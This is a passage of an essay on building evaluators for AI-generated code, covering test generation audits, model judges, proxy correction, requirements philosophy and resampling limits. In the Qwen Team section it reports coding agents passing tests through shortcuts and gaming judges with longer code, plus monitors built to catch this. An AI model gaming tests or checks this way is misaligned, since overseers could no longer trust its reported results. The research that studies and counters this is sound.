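A trusted program can break this circle by supplying the expected outputs. But a single program can mislead a search in another way. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) showed this with problems from programming competitions, whose websites keep large numbers of past submissions, some accepted as correct and others rejected.

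Two small models (7 and 9 billion parameters) read each problem and wrote up to three tests. Their expected outputs were unreliable. On 114 held-out problems, for inputs where three accepted programs gave the same answer, one model agreed with that answer 28% of the time and the other 50%. A common shortcut is therefore to discard the model's expected output, run the test input through one accepted program, and treat the result as correct.

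Liang and colleagues used this shortcut in a search that made six altered versions of the model's inputs and kept the tests that caught the most rejected submissions. They then measured the chosen tests on rejected submissions not used in the selection. The altered inputs seemed to help a good deal. Across two sets of problems and two models, they raised the share of faulty programs caught by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points.

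They then froze the chosen tests, ran the remaining accepted programs on them, and removed every test on which those programs crashed or disagreed. The gain fell to about 2 points on the separate problems and disappeared on the development problems.

Most of the removed tests had inputs that the problem didn't allow. Suppose a problem promises that a list will contain at least one number, and an altered test supplies an empty list. If the accepted program happens to print 0 and several rejected submissions crash, the test appears to catch several faults, although no answer to it is right or wrong. A search that rewards such tests gets better at finding forbidden inputs, and its rising score looks like learning. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the removed inputs without knowing where they came from. When the results were weighted to represent all the removed inputs, both students judged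 94.4% invalid and 3.6% valid, and they disagreed on the rest. Disagreement among accepted programs is therefore good evidence of a bad test, but not proof.

The audit also partly supports the view. When Liang and colleagues asked the models for fresh tests instead of altering old ones, with the same number of inputs to choose from, the audited results were 6 to 19 points better, so extra computation did improve the tests. Checking against one more accepted program also cut the false gain sharply, leaving an apparent gain of about 4 points. But people had written the accepted programs, and the website had already tested them.

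A further experiment tested whether the models learned from feedback. Over three rounds, the system told the model which faulty programs each of its earlier inputs had caught. A placebo version gave feedback in the same form, with similar counts, but shuffled which input had caught which program. Compared with asking for fresh tests, true feedback made one model worse by 6.1 points and the other better by 2.7, and shuffled feedback had almost the same effects (−6.2 and +3.2). On another 138 problems, true feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 points for one model and 0.3 for the other, but the larger difference vanished once the researchers matched the number of usable tests. They regard the value of detailed feedback as unresolved. Larger models might make better use of it.

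### What independent evidence would require

If agreement can come from a shared misreading, a second opinion is more useful when it is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Sion and April propose that a separate verifier write its tests from the specification before seeing the program, and that nobody change those tests afterwards. The verifier shouldn't see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. The builder receives examples of failures but not the verifier's tests, so that it can't simply write code to satisfy them. The builder also shouldn't be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier should gain nothing from a pass.

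They tried part of this on three small services containing 46 deliberate faults. A verifier that started in a fresh context, with no access to the builder's work, caught more faults than the builder's own tests, but it occasionally produced a wrong oracle. A verifier from another AI company didn't catch any more faults.

This supports the view, since the improvement came from running a model again under better conditions. But the builder's original programs in this study were correct, so the verifier was filling gaps in tests that had missed some interactions. The result is much weaker evidence that a fresh context, or another company's model, would correct a misreading that both models are inclined to make.

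The verifier also depended on a written specification, and it found places where the text was ambiguous. More computation can reveal such ambiguities, but someone then has to resolve them.

### The Qwen Team's four evaluators

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, makes the fullest case for building evaluators with models. It describes how the team evaluates coding agents during training. The evaluator's score serves as a reward, so training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that exploits a mistake in the evaluator.

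The team assesses evaluators by three criteria. Scalability is whether the evaluator can produce scores efficiently enough for training. Faithfulness is how fully the score reflects what the user wants. Robustness is whether the scores stay reliable on varied or hostile inputs, and when an improving model is optimizing against them. The team thinks most evaluators meet only two of these. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what users want. Model judges are scalable and more faithful, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but far too slow.

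Wei's argument about easy verification starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do. The Qwen Team thinks this is reversing for coding agents, because writing a plausible program has become easy and checking it hasn't.

The team's software turns changes that programmers made on the code-sharing site GitHub into training tasks. Each task comes with tests that must fail on the old code and pass with the programmers' own fix. This scales well, but the tests don't always match the written task. Some tasks refer to private discussions, and some tests require the code to reproduce a spelling mistake. The team built an agent that explores the code and judges whether the tests fit the instructions. In its best setting, where it could also see the programmers' fix, people agreed with 76% of its positive verdicts, and it found 87% of the tasks that people considered well matched.

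Tests can't easily check whether a web page looks good, so a model acts as the judge and scores the page against a checklist of about 26 items per task. Across 671 tasks, the judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Such a judge may be good enough to compare models on average but still be a poor guide to which of two candidates to keep.

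Models trained with this kind of judge also learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. The team's improved judge plans clicks and keystrokes, carries them out in a real browser, and scores the code along with a recording of the session. With this version, output length stayed stable. When the team used the improved judge to select training examples, an intermediate model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

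Senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant in their daily work, and a model labelled each of their replies as approving, neutral or disapproving. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% disapproving and only 3.5% approving. People rarely praise an assistant that has done its job and instead move on to the next request. The computation extracted judgments the engineers had already made, and training that used these labels raised the success rate on an internal benchmark to 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary training on the same conversations.

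An agent can judge a whole program written from scratch by turning the specification into a checklist, running the code and giving an overall score. Researchers tested this on 104 projects that already had test suites. Given up to four versions of a project, the best judge picked the one with the highest test score 70.4% of the time. Early versions of the judge often read the code without running it. Some repaired the bugs before scoring, or explained away failed tests. Better instructions helped up to a point, after which adding more rules made the judgments worse.

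Selecting training examples with such a judge raised a model's score to 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random selection of the same size. Using all the examples, about twice as many, without any judge gave a higher score of 24.8.

The team's most striking result is a drop in illegitimate passes, in which a model satisfies the tests through a shortcut instead of working out the repair. In ordinary training, 28.57% of attempts across three benchmarks ended this way. The team added a monitor that examines the record of each attempt and reduces the reward when it recognizes a shortcut. Periodically, another agent searches recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. With the monitor, illegitimate passes fell to 0.56%, and passes with no recognized shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

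The total pass rate, counting both kinds of pass, fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have chosen the worse model. But the 0.56% figure comes from the same monitor that shaped the training. A shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognize counts as a legitimate pass, so the true figure may be higher.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed evaluator stays effective as models improve, and that the two have to develop together. This supports the idea that models can help build evaluators. It also means the evaluator needs more work after the first version is ready, so maintenance uses up some of what the shop saved on building it.

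### Cheap proxies corrected by real results

Some evaluators are accurate but slow, and a model can build a fast substitute for them. But a search may reach candidates for which the substitute no longer works. In *Janus*, for example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a proxy to variants close to a natural fluorescent protein and used it to guide a search for brighter ones. As the search moved further from the natural protein, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

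Their system, also called Janus, keeps correcting its proxies:

1. A language model reads a description of the problem and writes small programs that predict how well a candidate will do.
2. The system adjusts the numbers in these proxies to fit the real results obtained so far.
3. The proxies that are best at picking out the top candidates rank the new ones.
4. The most promising candidates go to the real evaluator, along with some that the proxies are unsure about.
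5. The real results decide which candidates the search keeps, and the system uses them to correct the proxies.

Janus also occasionally sends a candidate to the real evaluator without using the proxies, in case they all make the same mistake.

Liu and colleagues tested Janus on five design problems, including battery charging, network traffic and deliveries of perishable goods. Janus reached 99% of the final improvement achieved by a similar search without proxies, and used 59.1% fewer real evaluations on average. The reduction ranged from 17% on an optical component to 83% on the deliveries. The team ran each method only three times per problem, and the "real" evaluators were simulations. A physical battery test can take about four days, and its results may be noisier than a simulator's.

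In a separate test, the language model's general knowledge of networks evidently made up partly for a shortage of simulation data. The task was to predict how many computers could send data at once before a network became congested, and all the methods learned from the same twelve simulations. The proxy that the model wrote missed the right point by half a step on average, while the best conventional method missed it by more than two steps. The proxies still needed the twelve results, and in Janus itself no candidate entered the search's population based on a proxy alone.

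With the same average saving, the shop in the refund example would need to test about 409 of its thousand candidates for their effect on repeat orders, which would take roughly ten years instead of twenty-five.

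## The view that people must decide what counts as correct

A system like Janus could learn to predict which refund candidate brings customers back, but somebody would first have to choose repeat orders as the goal. The shop could aim for fewer complaints or lower costs instead. People who hold the third view think every evaluator contains choices like this one, which people have to make. They think the standard has to come from people, even if nobody looks at each candidate. Software engineers were making versions of this claim long before language models could write code.

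### What the customer wants and what the program does

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1987) separated the essential difficulty of building software, which is working out in full detail what it should do, from the accidental difficulty of expressing that in code. He pointed out that even a perfect proof of correctness would show only that a program met its specification, and he thought the hardest part of the job was arriving at a complete and consistent specification. Interviewing the client doesn't solve this, because "the client does not know what he wants" and has rarely thought about the details. Brooks believed nobody could fully specify a modern software product before trying some versions of it.

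Brooks also expected only marginal gains from tools that make a design easier to express. That forecast now looks wrong for some work. Sumner's port of Bun took eleven days instead of an estimated year. But the old program already defined nearly everything the new one should do, so the difficulty of the port was almost entirely accidental in Brooks's sense.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes wishes from facts. Suppose the refund shop wants every customer who returns an item on time to get her money back. That wish is the requirement, *R*. The environment assertions, *E*, are facts that hold whatever the program does, for example that the bank credits a customer within three days of a valid instruction. The specification, *S*, covers only events that the program shares with the outside world. When the courier's scan arrives, the program must send the bank an instruction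 for the right amount. Jackson writes the relation as

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

which means that *R* follows logically from *E* and *S* together. If *E* is false, perhaps because the bank drops instructions for closed accounts, the program can meet its specification perfectly and the customer still gets nothing. *R* also doesn't follow from *E* alone. The facts about banks and couriers are the same whether the shop wants to refund on-time returns, all returns or none.

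Jackson and Pamela Zave published a fuller framework the same year in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". A requirement expresses what the customer desires from the project, according to the paper's definitions as given in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*. Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements. A requirement for the refund service concerns parcels and money, so reading the code more closely can't be enough to reveal it.

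The philosopher Raymond Turner argues that a specification differs from a description because people give it "correctness jurisdiction" over the program, as Angius, Primiero and Turner explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. Suppose the shop has a table of orders and refund amounts, and the service pays something different. Someone then corrects the service if the table is a specification, or the table if it is a description. The table could be identical in both cases, so studying it won't show which it is. Turner grants that people also revise specifications, for example when one is too expensive to meet or misstates what users wanted.

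The same article mentions a device that could be an AND gate or an OR gate. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If a high voltage means "true", the device computes AND. If a high voltage means "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, which is OR. An engineer can measure every voltage and still not know which gate it is until someone defines what the voltages mean.

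### The argument in steps

The argument that technical facts can't settle what is correct has five steps:

1. Two candidates give different outputs on one input.
2. One evaluator accepts the first output and rejects the second. Another evaluator does the reverse.
3. The technical facts include what each candidate does and what effects it has. Both evaluators fit all of these facts, because they disagree only about which output is acceptable.
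4. More compute can reveal further consequences of the technical facts, but these fit both evaluators too.
5. The rule for choosing between the evaluators must therefore come from somewhere else, which in practice means from what people want or have decided.

In the refund illustration, suppose the shop has decided that customers have thirty days from delivery. A parcel reaches a customer in Los Angeles at noon on 1 June, which is day 0, so day 30 is 1 July. She asks for her $36 back at 8 p.m. on 1 July. The shop's server runs on UTC, the international standard time, which is seven hours ahead of Los Angeles in summer, so its clock reads 3 a.m. on 2 July, day 31. Candidate A uses the buyer's date and issues the refund, while Candidate B uses the server's date and rejects her request.

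One test suite might require a payment here and another might require a refusal, and both would describe the two candidates accurately. Another reading allows thirty 24-hour periods, or 720 hours. A third candidate using that reading would also refuse this request, which comes 728 hours after delivery, but its results would differ from B's for other customers.

More compute would help the shop understand the choice. The shop could find every request from last year on which the candidates disagree, and might learn that paying them all would have cost $5,000. It might even predict how many of the refused customers would shop elsewhere. But these numbers are a reason to prefer one candidate only if the shop cares about profit, or about keeping its promise as customers understood it. If the owner said that the service should always follow the more profitable rule, technical facts could settle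 this case and many others, but only because she had chosen profit as the aim.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a case in which an automated check found a flaw in a specification that expert reviewers had missed. GPT-4 had written the specification for a function that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. The reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The check took tests with known correct outputs, altered the outputs, and saw whether the specification rejected the altered ones, so it needed the correct outputs to begin with.

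The argument also applies to the discounted shirt. An evaluator that expects $40 and one that expects $36 are both consistent with every fact about the code, yet nobody at the shop would hesitate over which is right. So the argument shows that people have to supply part of the standard, but not that doing so takes them long.

### Why this is not Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, also limits what evaluators can do and is easy to confuse with this argument. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "always returns the right refund". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs or restricted kinds of program.

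The theorem limits checking against a specification that someone has already chosen. Even if a machine could check any program against any specification, the shop would still have to pick a rule. The machine would report that candidate A meets the rule based on the buyer's date and candidate B meets the rule based on the server's date.

People must still make this choice when the theorem is not an obstacle. Suppose the deadline calculation depends only on the buyer's time zone, the hour and the number of days since delivery. With 24 zones, 24 hours and 60 days, there are 34,560 combinations. If both candidates always finish, a computer can run them on every combination in moments and list all the differences, but the list doesn't show which candidate is right.

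### Standards that nearly everyone shares

There are at least five replies to the argument. Four use facts about people, and only the appeal to simplicity is meant to work without them.

The first reply is that people don't have to decide every standard afresh, because they already agree on many. Hardly anyone wants a program that crashes, leaks passwords or loses money, so an evaluator can test for such failures without consulting anyone, as fuzzing does.

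This works because people agree on these standards, but even these have exceptions. If the refund service loses contact with its database halfway through a payment, the shop may prefer it to stop rather than continue with a guess. Shared standards also don't settle many cases. Both time-zone candidates run without crashing, and a shop could reasonably use either.

A shop can avoid some of these decisions by adopting someone else's. Brooks observed that companies rejected ready-made payroll software in the 1950s and 1960s because their needs were too particular, but bought it widely in the 1980s. He thought that neither the software nor the needs had changed much, but that computers had become so cheap that a custom program seemed too expensive by comparison, so companies changed their payroll procedures to suit the package. The refund shop could likewise accept whatever deadline rule comes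 with standard shop software. In that case, someone at the software company has chosen the rule or failed to notice there was a choice, and the shop has decided to accept it.

### The simplest specification

The second reply is that when several specifications fit, the evaluator should use the simplest. Scientists prefer simple theories, and choosing the simplest specification seems to require no facts about what anyone wants.

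Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied a related problem, in which a machine watches what a person does and tries to work out what she wants. They describe her behaviour as a policy, *π*, which gives her action in every situation. Her wishes are a reward function, *R*, which scores each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, turns wishes into behaviour, with whatever mistakes and biases she has, so that

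*p*(*R*) = *π*

Even if the machine knows *π* perfectly, it has to work out both *p* and *R* from it, and any reward function will fit. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces *π* is compatible with every *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd explanations that predict her behaviour exactly:

- She wants nothing, and acts this way regardless.
- She wants to do precisely what she does in each situation, and never makes a mistake.
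- She wants to avoid precisely what she does, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

A preference for simplicity does not rule out these absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the explanation. Each absurd explanation is about as short as any explanation can be, because it adds very little to the description of *π*. A sensible account of someone's wishes and biases takes longer to describe. It also has an opposite of nearly the same length, since reversing the signs of both *p* and *R* gives a person who wants the opposite and pursues it exactly backwards.

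These results depend on how simplicity is measured. The length of a description varies with the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, but what makes a language reasonable is an open question. They conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about the person's wishes or planning, which it can't get from observation. They connect this with David Hume's argument that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is. They also note that people often agree when they judge each other irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

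Their subject is human preferences, so the result applies to program specifications only by analogy, though the analogy seems good. The shortest specification that fits a candidate program is "whatever this program does is correct", which accepts every bug. In the time-zone case, using the server's date probably makes the code shorter, because the program doesn't have to look up where the buyer lives. That difference would disappear in a language with a built-in command for the buyer's date, and it is unlikely to matter to a customer who loses $36.

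Simplicity can still be a useful way to break ties if the people involved prefer simple rules. The shop might well want a deadline that its staff can explain in one sentence. In that case, an evaluator that favored the simpler rule would be relying on the shop's preference.

### Documents and past behaviour

The third reply is that people have already left plenty of evidence of what they want. Programs have comments and descriptive names, companies publish policies, and old systems keep records. A model can read all of this much faster than a person can answer questions about it.

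Lahiri describes some success with this approach. Language models read descriptions of Java code and wrote conditions that its results should satisfy. These conditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection, including some that the older tool Daikon had missed. Daikon infers conditions from a program's runs, so they reflect only what the program has done. Current models might catch more, since these results come from GPT-4 and other models of that time.

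The evidence is least helpful in cases that nobody had considered. The shop's policy page may say "within 30 days" without specifying which clock to use. Its records may show that the old service always refused requests like the one from Los Angeles, but perhaps only because a programmer used the default clock years ago. The records can't show whether the owner chose this rule, never noticed it, or noticed it and disliked it. Brooks thought that even a request to make the new software work like the old manual system was too simple, because clients never want exactly that.

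Ordinary words cause similar trouble. Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, and whether one flight can be split into two legs flown by different planes. Airline staff can use the word without settling these questions, but someone must answer them before a program can count flights.

Documents and records are evidence about people, so a model that uses them goes beyond the technical facts. This is not a problem for someone who wants a working refund service, but it means the model depends on decisions people have already made.

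### Predicting the choice

The fourth reply is that a model might predict what people would choose in cases they haven't considered, and that a good enough prediction makes asking them unnecessary. Models are trained on a large amount of text about what people want from software, and from a very short request they can often predict correctly what someone wants.

Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. A typical model writes a program that turns 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number. A user who wanted only the numbers that appear once would expect 1, 3, 4. The first result is probably what most people mean, but it is wrong for this user, and nothing in the request shows which result the user wants.

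A model that knew the user's earlier decisions could do better, but small errors would still add up. If it predicted each of the shop owner's choices with 95% accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get ten choices all right about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). Someone would also have to compare its predictions with the owner's real answers to measure that accuracy.

These predictions are about what people would decide, so they don't contradict the argument, but they could greatly reduce the number of decisions people make themselves. A shop might reasonably accept an occasional wrong guess on low-stakes choices. Even a correct prediction of what the owner would decide doesn't settle whether the model may act on it, or whose wishes should take priority if she and her customers disagree.

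### How many questions it takes

The remaining reply is that we can simply ask people. Suppose the refund policy in the illustration leaves ten separate questions open, such as which clock to use, whether sale items qualify and whether a damaged box matters. If each question has two possible answers, the policy allows 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, different specifications. Suppose all are equally likely.

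Each yes-or-no answer divides the remaining specifications into two groups, at least one of which contains half of them or more. Starting from 1,024 specifications, 512 may therefore remain after one answer and 256 after two. Since *k* answers can separate at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> specifications, separating 1,024 takes at least 10 answers, and 10 are enough if every question divides the remaining specifications evenly. Because the specifications are equally likely, no strategy can average fewer than 10. A million specifications would take only 20 answers.

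Good predictions reduce the number of questions. Suppose a model gives one of the 1,024 specifications a 90% chance of being right, and that figure is accurate. Asking the owner about that specification first gets a yes nine times out of ten. Otherwise, ten more questions are enough to separate the rest, so the average is at most two questions (1 + 0.1 × 10). A fuller answer than yes or no can also help. An owner who says "always go by what the customer sees" may have settled several questions at once.

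The number of questions the owner must answer can therefore be very small compared with the thousands of candidates in a search, as long as somebody finds the right questions and she can answer them. But the calculation includes only the number of answers, not the time they take, and she might give ten answers in five minutes or need a month for one of them.

TiCoder, a system mostly from Microsoft, looks for good questions by running candidates. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works. A model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, and the system runs every test on every candidate. It gives each test a score:

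score = smaller group ÷ larger group

The two groups are the candidates that pass the test and those that fail it. A score near 1 means the test splits the candidates almost evenly, so a yes or a no will eliminate about half of them. The system shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether it matches what she wants. She can answer "yes", "no", or "undefined" if the program doesn't have to handle that input. The system removes the candidates that conflict with her answer and asks again.

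One question of this kind would fix the earlier CodeT example, in which sixty candidates refunded $40, thirty refunded $36, and CodeT chose the larger group. A test that expects $36 splits the candidates thirty to sixty, giving it a score of 0.5. If the owner confirms that $36 is correct, the sixty wrong candidates are discarded. Unlike CodeT, TiCoder gets new information from the user.

However, TiCoder can find a question only where its candidates differ. If every candidate reflects the same misreading, such as using the server's clock, a test of the time-zone case puts them all in one group and scores zero, so TiCoder won't ask the owner about it.

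In a small study, fifteen professional developers tried TiCoder on short programming tasks. According to Lahiri, who helped to develop the system, they judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with it and 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort when using it. Fakhoury and colleagues then ran a bigger test with four models on two sets of Python tasks, in which a hidden correct program, rather than a person, answered the system's questions. Within five questions, the share of tasks on which the system's first suggestion was right rose by about 46 percentage points on average. Real users would sometimes answer wrongly, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that users may be unable to judge tests that need a complicated setup.

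### When agents ask

An agent also has to recognise when a question is worth asking. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models built structures from blocks by following instructions that sometimes left out a detail. In a pilot experiment with no penalty for questions, the models asked on almost every incomplete instruction. The researchers then deducted 5 points for a question, with 10 points for a correct structure and a loss of 10 for a wrong one. If an answer guarantees success, asking earns 5 points. A guess that is right with probability *p* earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average, so asking scores higher on average only if *p* is below 75%. An agent working for the shop faces a similar trade-off, because every question takes up the owner's time.

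Many agents seem to ask for clarification too rarely. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested them on tasks with missing or ambiguous information, using several harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools. With most harnesses, agents asked in only 8.5% to 10.7% of cases, and with one, in 26.6%. When the goal itself was incomplete, having the full information raised the success rate by an estimated 15.3 points. The benefit was much smaller for agents that broke a constraint. These estimates come from comparing runs with complete and incomplete instructions, not from agents that asked and got an answer.

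Agents can learn to ask for clarification more often. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask 84% of the time, although these were general requests and not programming tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested coding agents on software issues with details removed. The agents resolved more of the issues when they could get the missing details from a user.

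In most of these experiments, the answer existed before the question. Another language model answered the block-building models' questions, and its answers were consistently correct. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, is somewhat more realistic because its scripted users may give partial replies or introduce new ambiguities. The shop's owner may never have thought about time zones, so she would have to make a decision instead of remembering one. Brooks's advice for clients like her was to build a quick prototype and let them try it. Code generators have made prototypes easy to build, and she could look at the refusal that candidate B would send to a customer at 8 p.m. on the last day.

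## Whether more search makes up for a weak evaluator

Once the shop's owner has settled the rules, an engineer can write tests for them. But the tests will cover only some of the requests customers might make, so some wrong refund programs will pass. Since candidate programs are easy to generate, the shop could generate many more instead of improving the tests. Whether this helps depends on how often a correct program passes compared with a wrong one.

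### The ceiling on resampling

The simplest search is resampling, in which a model writes new programs from scratch until the evaluator accepts one. Let *p* be the probability that a sample is correct and passes, and *f* the probability that it is wrong and passes. The evaluator then rejects a sample with probability 1 − *p* − *f*.

To end with a correct program on attempt *k*, the search needs *k* − 1 rejections followed by a correct program that passes. The probability of this is (1 − *p* − *f*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> × *p*. Adding these up for the first *N* attempts gives

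probability of ending with a correct program = *p* / (*p* + *f*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>]

The bracket is the probability that at least one of *N* samples passes. Drawing more samples brings it closer to 1 but doesn't change the fraction in front, so the share of passing programs that are correct stays at *p* / (*p* + *f*).

Suppose *p* is 0.20 and *f* is 0.05. The ceiling is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. A search that allows ten samples returns a correct program 75.5% of the time, a wrong one 18.9% of the time and nothing 5.6% of the time. With a hundred samples, it almost always returns a program, but that program is still wrong one time in five.

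To reach 99%, the shop would need an *f* of about 0.002 (0.20 / 99), so the evaluator would have to pass roughly one twenty-fifth as many wrong programs without rejecting more correct ones. A second check would have to catch about 96% of the wrong programs that pass the first.

A better generator also raises the ceiling. If the evaluator in this example accepts every correct program, then 20% of samples are correct and it passes 6.25% of the wrong ones (0.05 / 0.80). With the same tests, the ceiling for a model that wrote correct programs 86% of the time would be 99%.

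The derivation assumes a single task, independent samples, constant *p* and *f*, and no other way to choose among programs that pass. Running the evaluator again doesn't provide one, since a fixed test suite will normally give the same result every time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated checks of the same candidate are not independent. It also shows that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most *N* times the share of wrong candidates that pass. If that share is 0.1%, a search with ten samples loses at most one percentage point. A small trial can therefore make an evaluator look nearly perfect even if a much larger search would reach the ceiling.

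### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A team usually runs a search on many tasks of varying difficulty. In another invented example, 500 of 1,000 tasks are easy, with *p* = 0.50 and *f* = 0.02, and the other 500 are hard, with *p* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.04. A correct program earns one point and a wrong one loses two.

| Samples allowed per task | Correct programs returned | Wrong programs returned | Points |
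|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 30 | 195 |
| 3 | 442 | 74 | 294 |
| 10 | 521 | 180 | 161 |
| Unlimited | 581 | 419 | −257 |

The number of correct programs keeps rising with more samples, but the total score is highest at three. Although the evaluator stays the same, a growing share of the remaining tasks are hard, because the easy ones soon produce a program that passes. After three rejections, the chance that a task is hard has risen from 50% to 89%. The share of passing programs that are wrong rises from 11% on the first attempt to 36% on the fourth.

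### Two studies from 2024

Much of the enthusiasm for resampling came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The paper measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%.

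Resampling could also save money. With the same supporting software, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues in five attempts per issue, for $10.80 in total, while GPT-4o solved 24% in one attempt per issue, for $39.

These figures count any patch that passes the benchmark's own tests as correct, including false acceptances, so the share of issues with a correct patch may be lower than 56%. Most of the benefit disappeared when Brown and colleagues had to pick answers to mathematics problems without an automatic checker. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Majority voting and reward models (models trained to score answers) raised the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

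Later that year, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the false acceptances directly in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, each with a limited set of original tests and a much larger extended set that other researchers had added. The original tests served as the evaluator and the extended tests stood in for the truth, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false acceptance. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

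The models, which included GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families, generated at least 200 samples per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some weaker models, programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could make these models as accurate.

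Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a benefit of 1 and each false acceptance a penalty between 0 and 8, and left out the cost of computation. The best number of samples was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. As in the invented table, this was because most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model, and the hard ones remained after the easy ones were solved.

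The result varied by model. For the Code Llama and Command families, false acceptances rose more slowly with the number of attempts, so the best number of samples was much higher when accepting a wrong program did little harm. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Some tasks were also ambiguous about unusual inputs, so some of the "wrong" programs may only have made a different reasonable choice. All the models are now old, and current ones would make fewer mistakes on tasks this short, which would change the height of the ceiling but not remove it.

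### What later work confirms and revises

The rise in false acceptances on hard tasks has also appeared in mathematics. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped problems by how many samples they needed before any answer passed. Human experts checked a random selection of the accepted answers and found that a larger share were wrong on problems that had needed more samples. Language models doing the same check underestimated the errors. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) derives a similar result for searches that keep the highest-scoring answer instead of the first one that passes.

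One response is to stop early on hard tasks and use the samples on other tasks. According to *Give Up to Get More* (2026), inputs with low pass rates produced longer outputs, so concentrating on solvable inputs also saves computation. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compared a method that moves between tasks with one that stays on each task until something passes. The first method solved more tasks at a range of budgets, even with an imperfect evaluator. Its lead narrowed at intermediate budgets because, after false acceptances, the second method moved on from hard tasks it would otherwise have kept sampling.

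Stroebl and colleagues worked with evaluators that never reject a correct program, and thought false rejections mattered less because the search could draw more samples. They noted that an evaluator might reject every correct solution to a task, but said it was unclear whether this happened in practice. Newer evidence shows that it does when models write the evaluators. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checkers, which are programs that models had written to check the work of AI agents. Between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections came from checkers that rejected every example they were given, good or bad. About a third of the 222 checkers in one batch did this. With such a checker, *p* in the formula is zero, so the search will never accept a correct program, however many samples it draws.

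### When candidates learn from the tests

Most coding agents revise a rejected program instead of starting from scratch, so *p* and *f* change from one attempt to the next. If feedback doubles *p* from 0.20 to 0.40 and leaves *f* at 0.05, the ceiling rises from 80% to 89%. If it instead doubles *f* to 0.10 and leaves *p* at 0.20, the ceiling falls to 67%. An error message that reveals a real misunderstanding might raise *p*, while repeated adjustments to fit a few visible tests might raise *f*.

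Errors can also build up when accepted candidates guide the rest of the search. *NOVA* (2026) models this process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of proposals are correct and new, 90% are wrong, and the evaluator accepts all of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. About 8% of accepted proposals are then wrong. Once the search has found most of the good ideas, perhaps only 0.5% of proposals are correct and new, 90% are still wrong, and the rest are correct but repeat earlier finds. Excluding the repeats, about 64% of accepted proposals are then wrong. The search builds on these errors, which makes similar ones more likely.

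*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that revise their work against visible tests build programs that work in general. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately. The held-out tests, which the agents never see, combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test would require both in one query.

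Nearly all the agents passed almost all of the visible tests. The gap between their scores on the visible and held-out tests tended to grow with the size of the program. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 percentage points. On those above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

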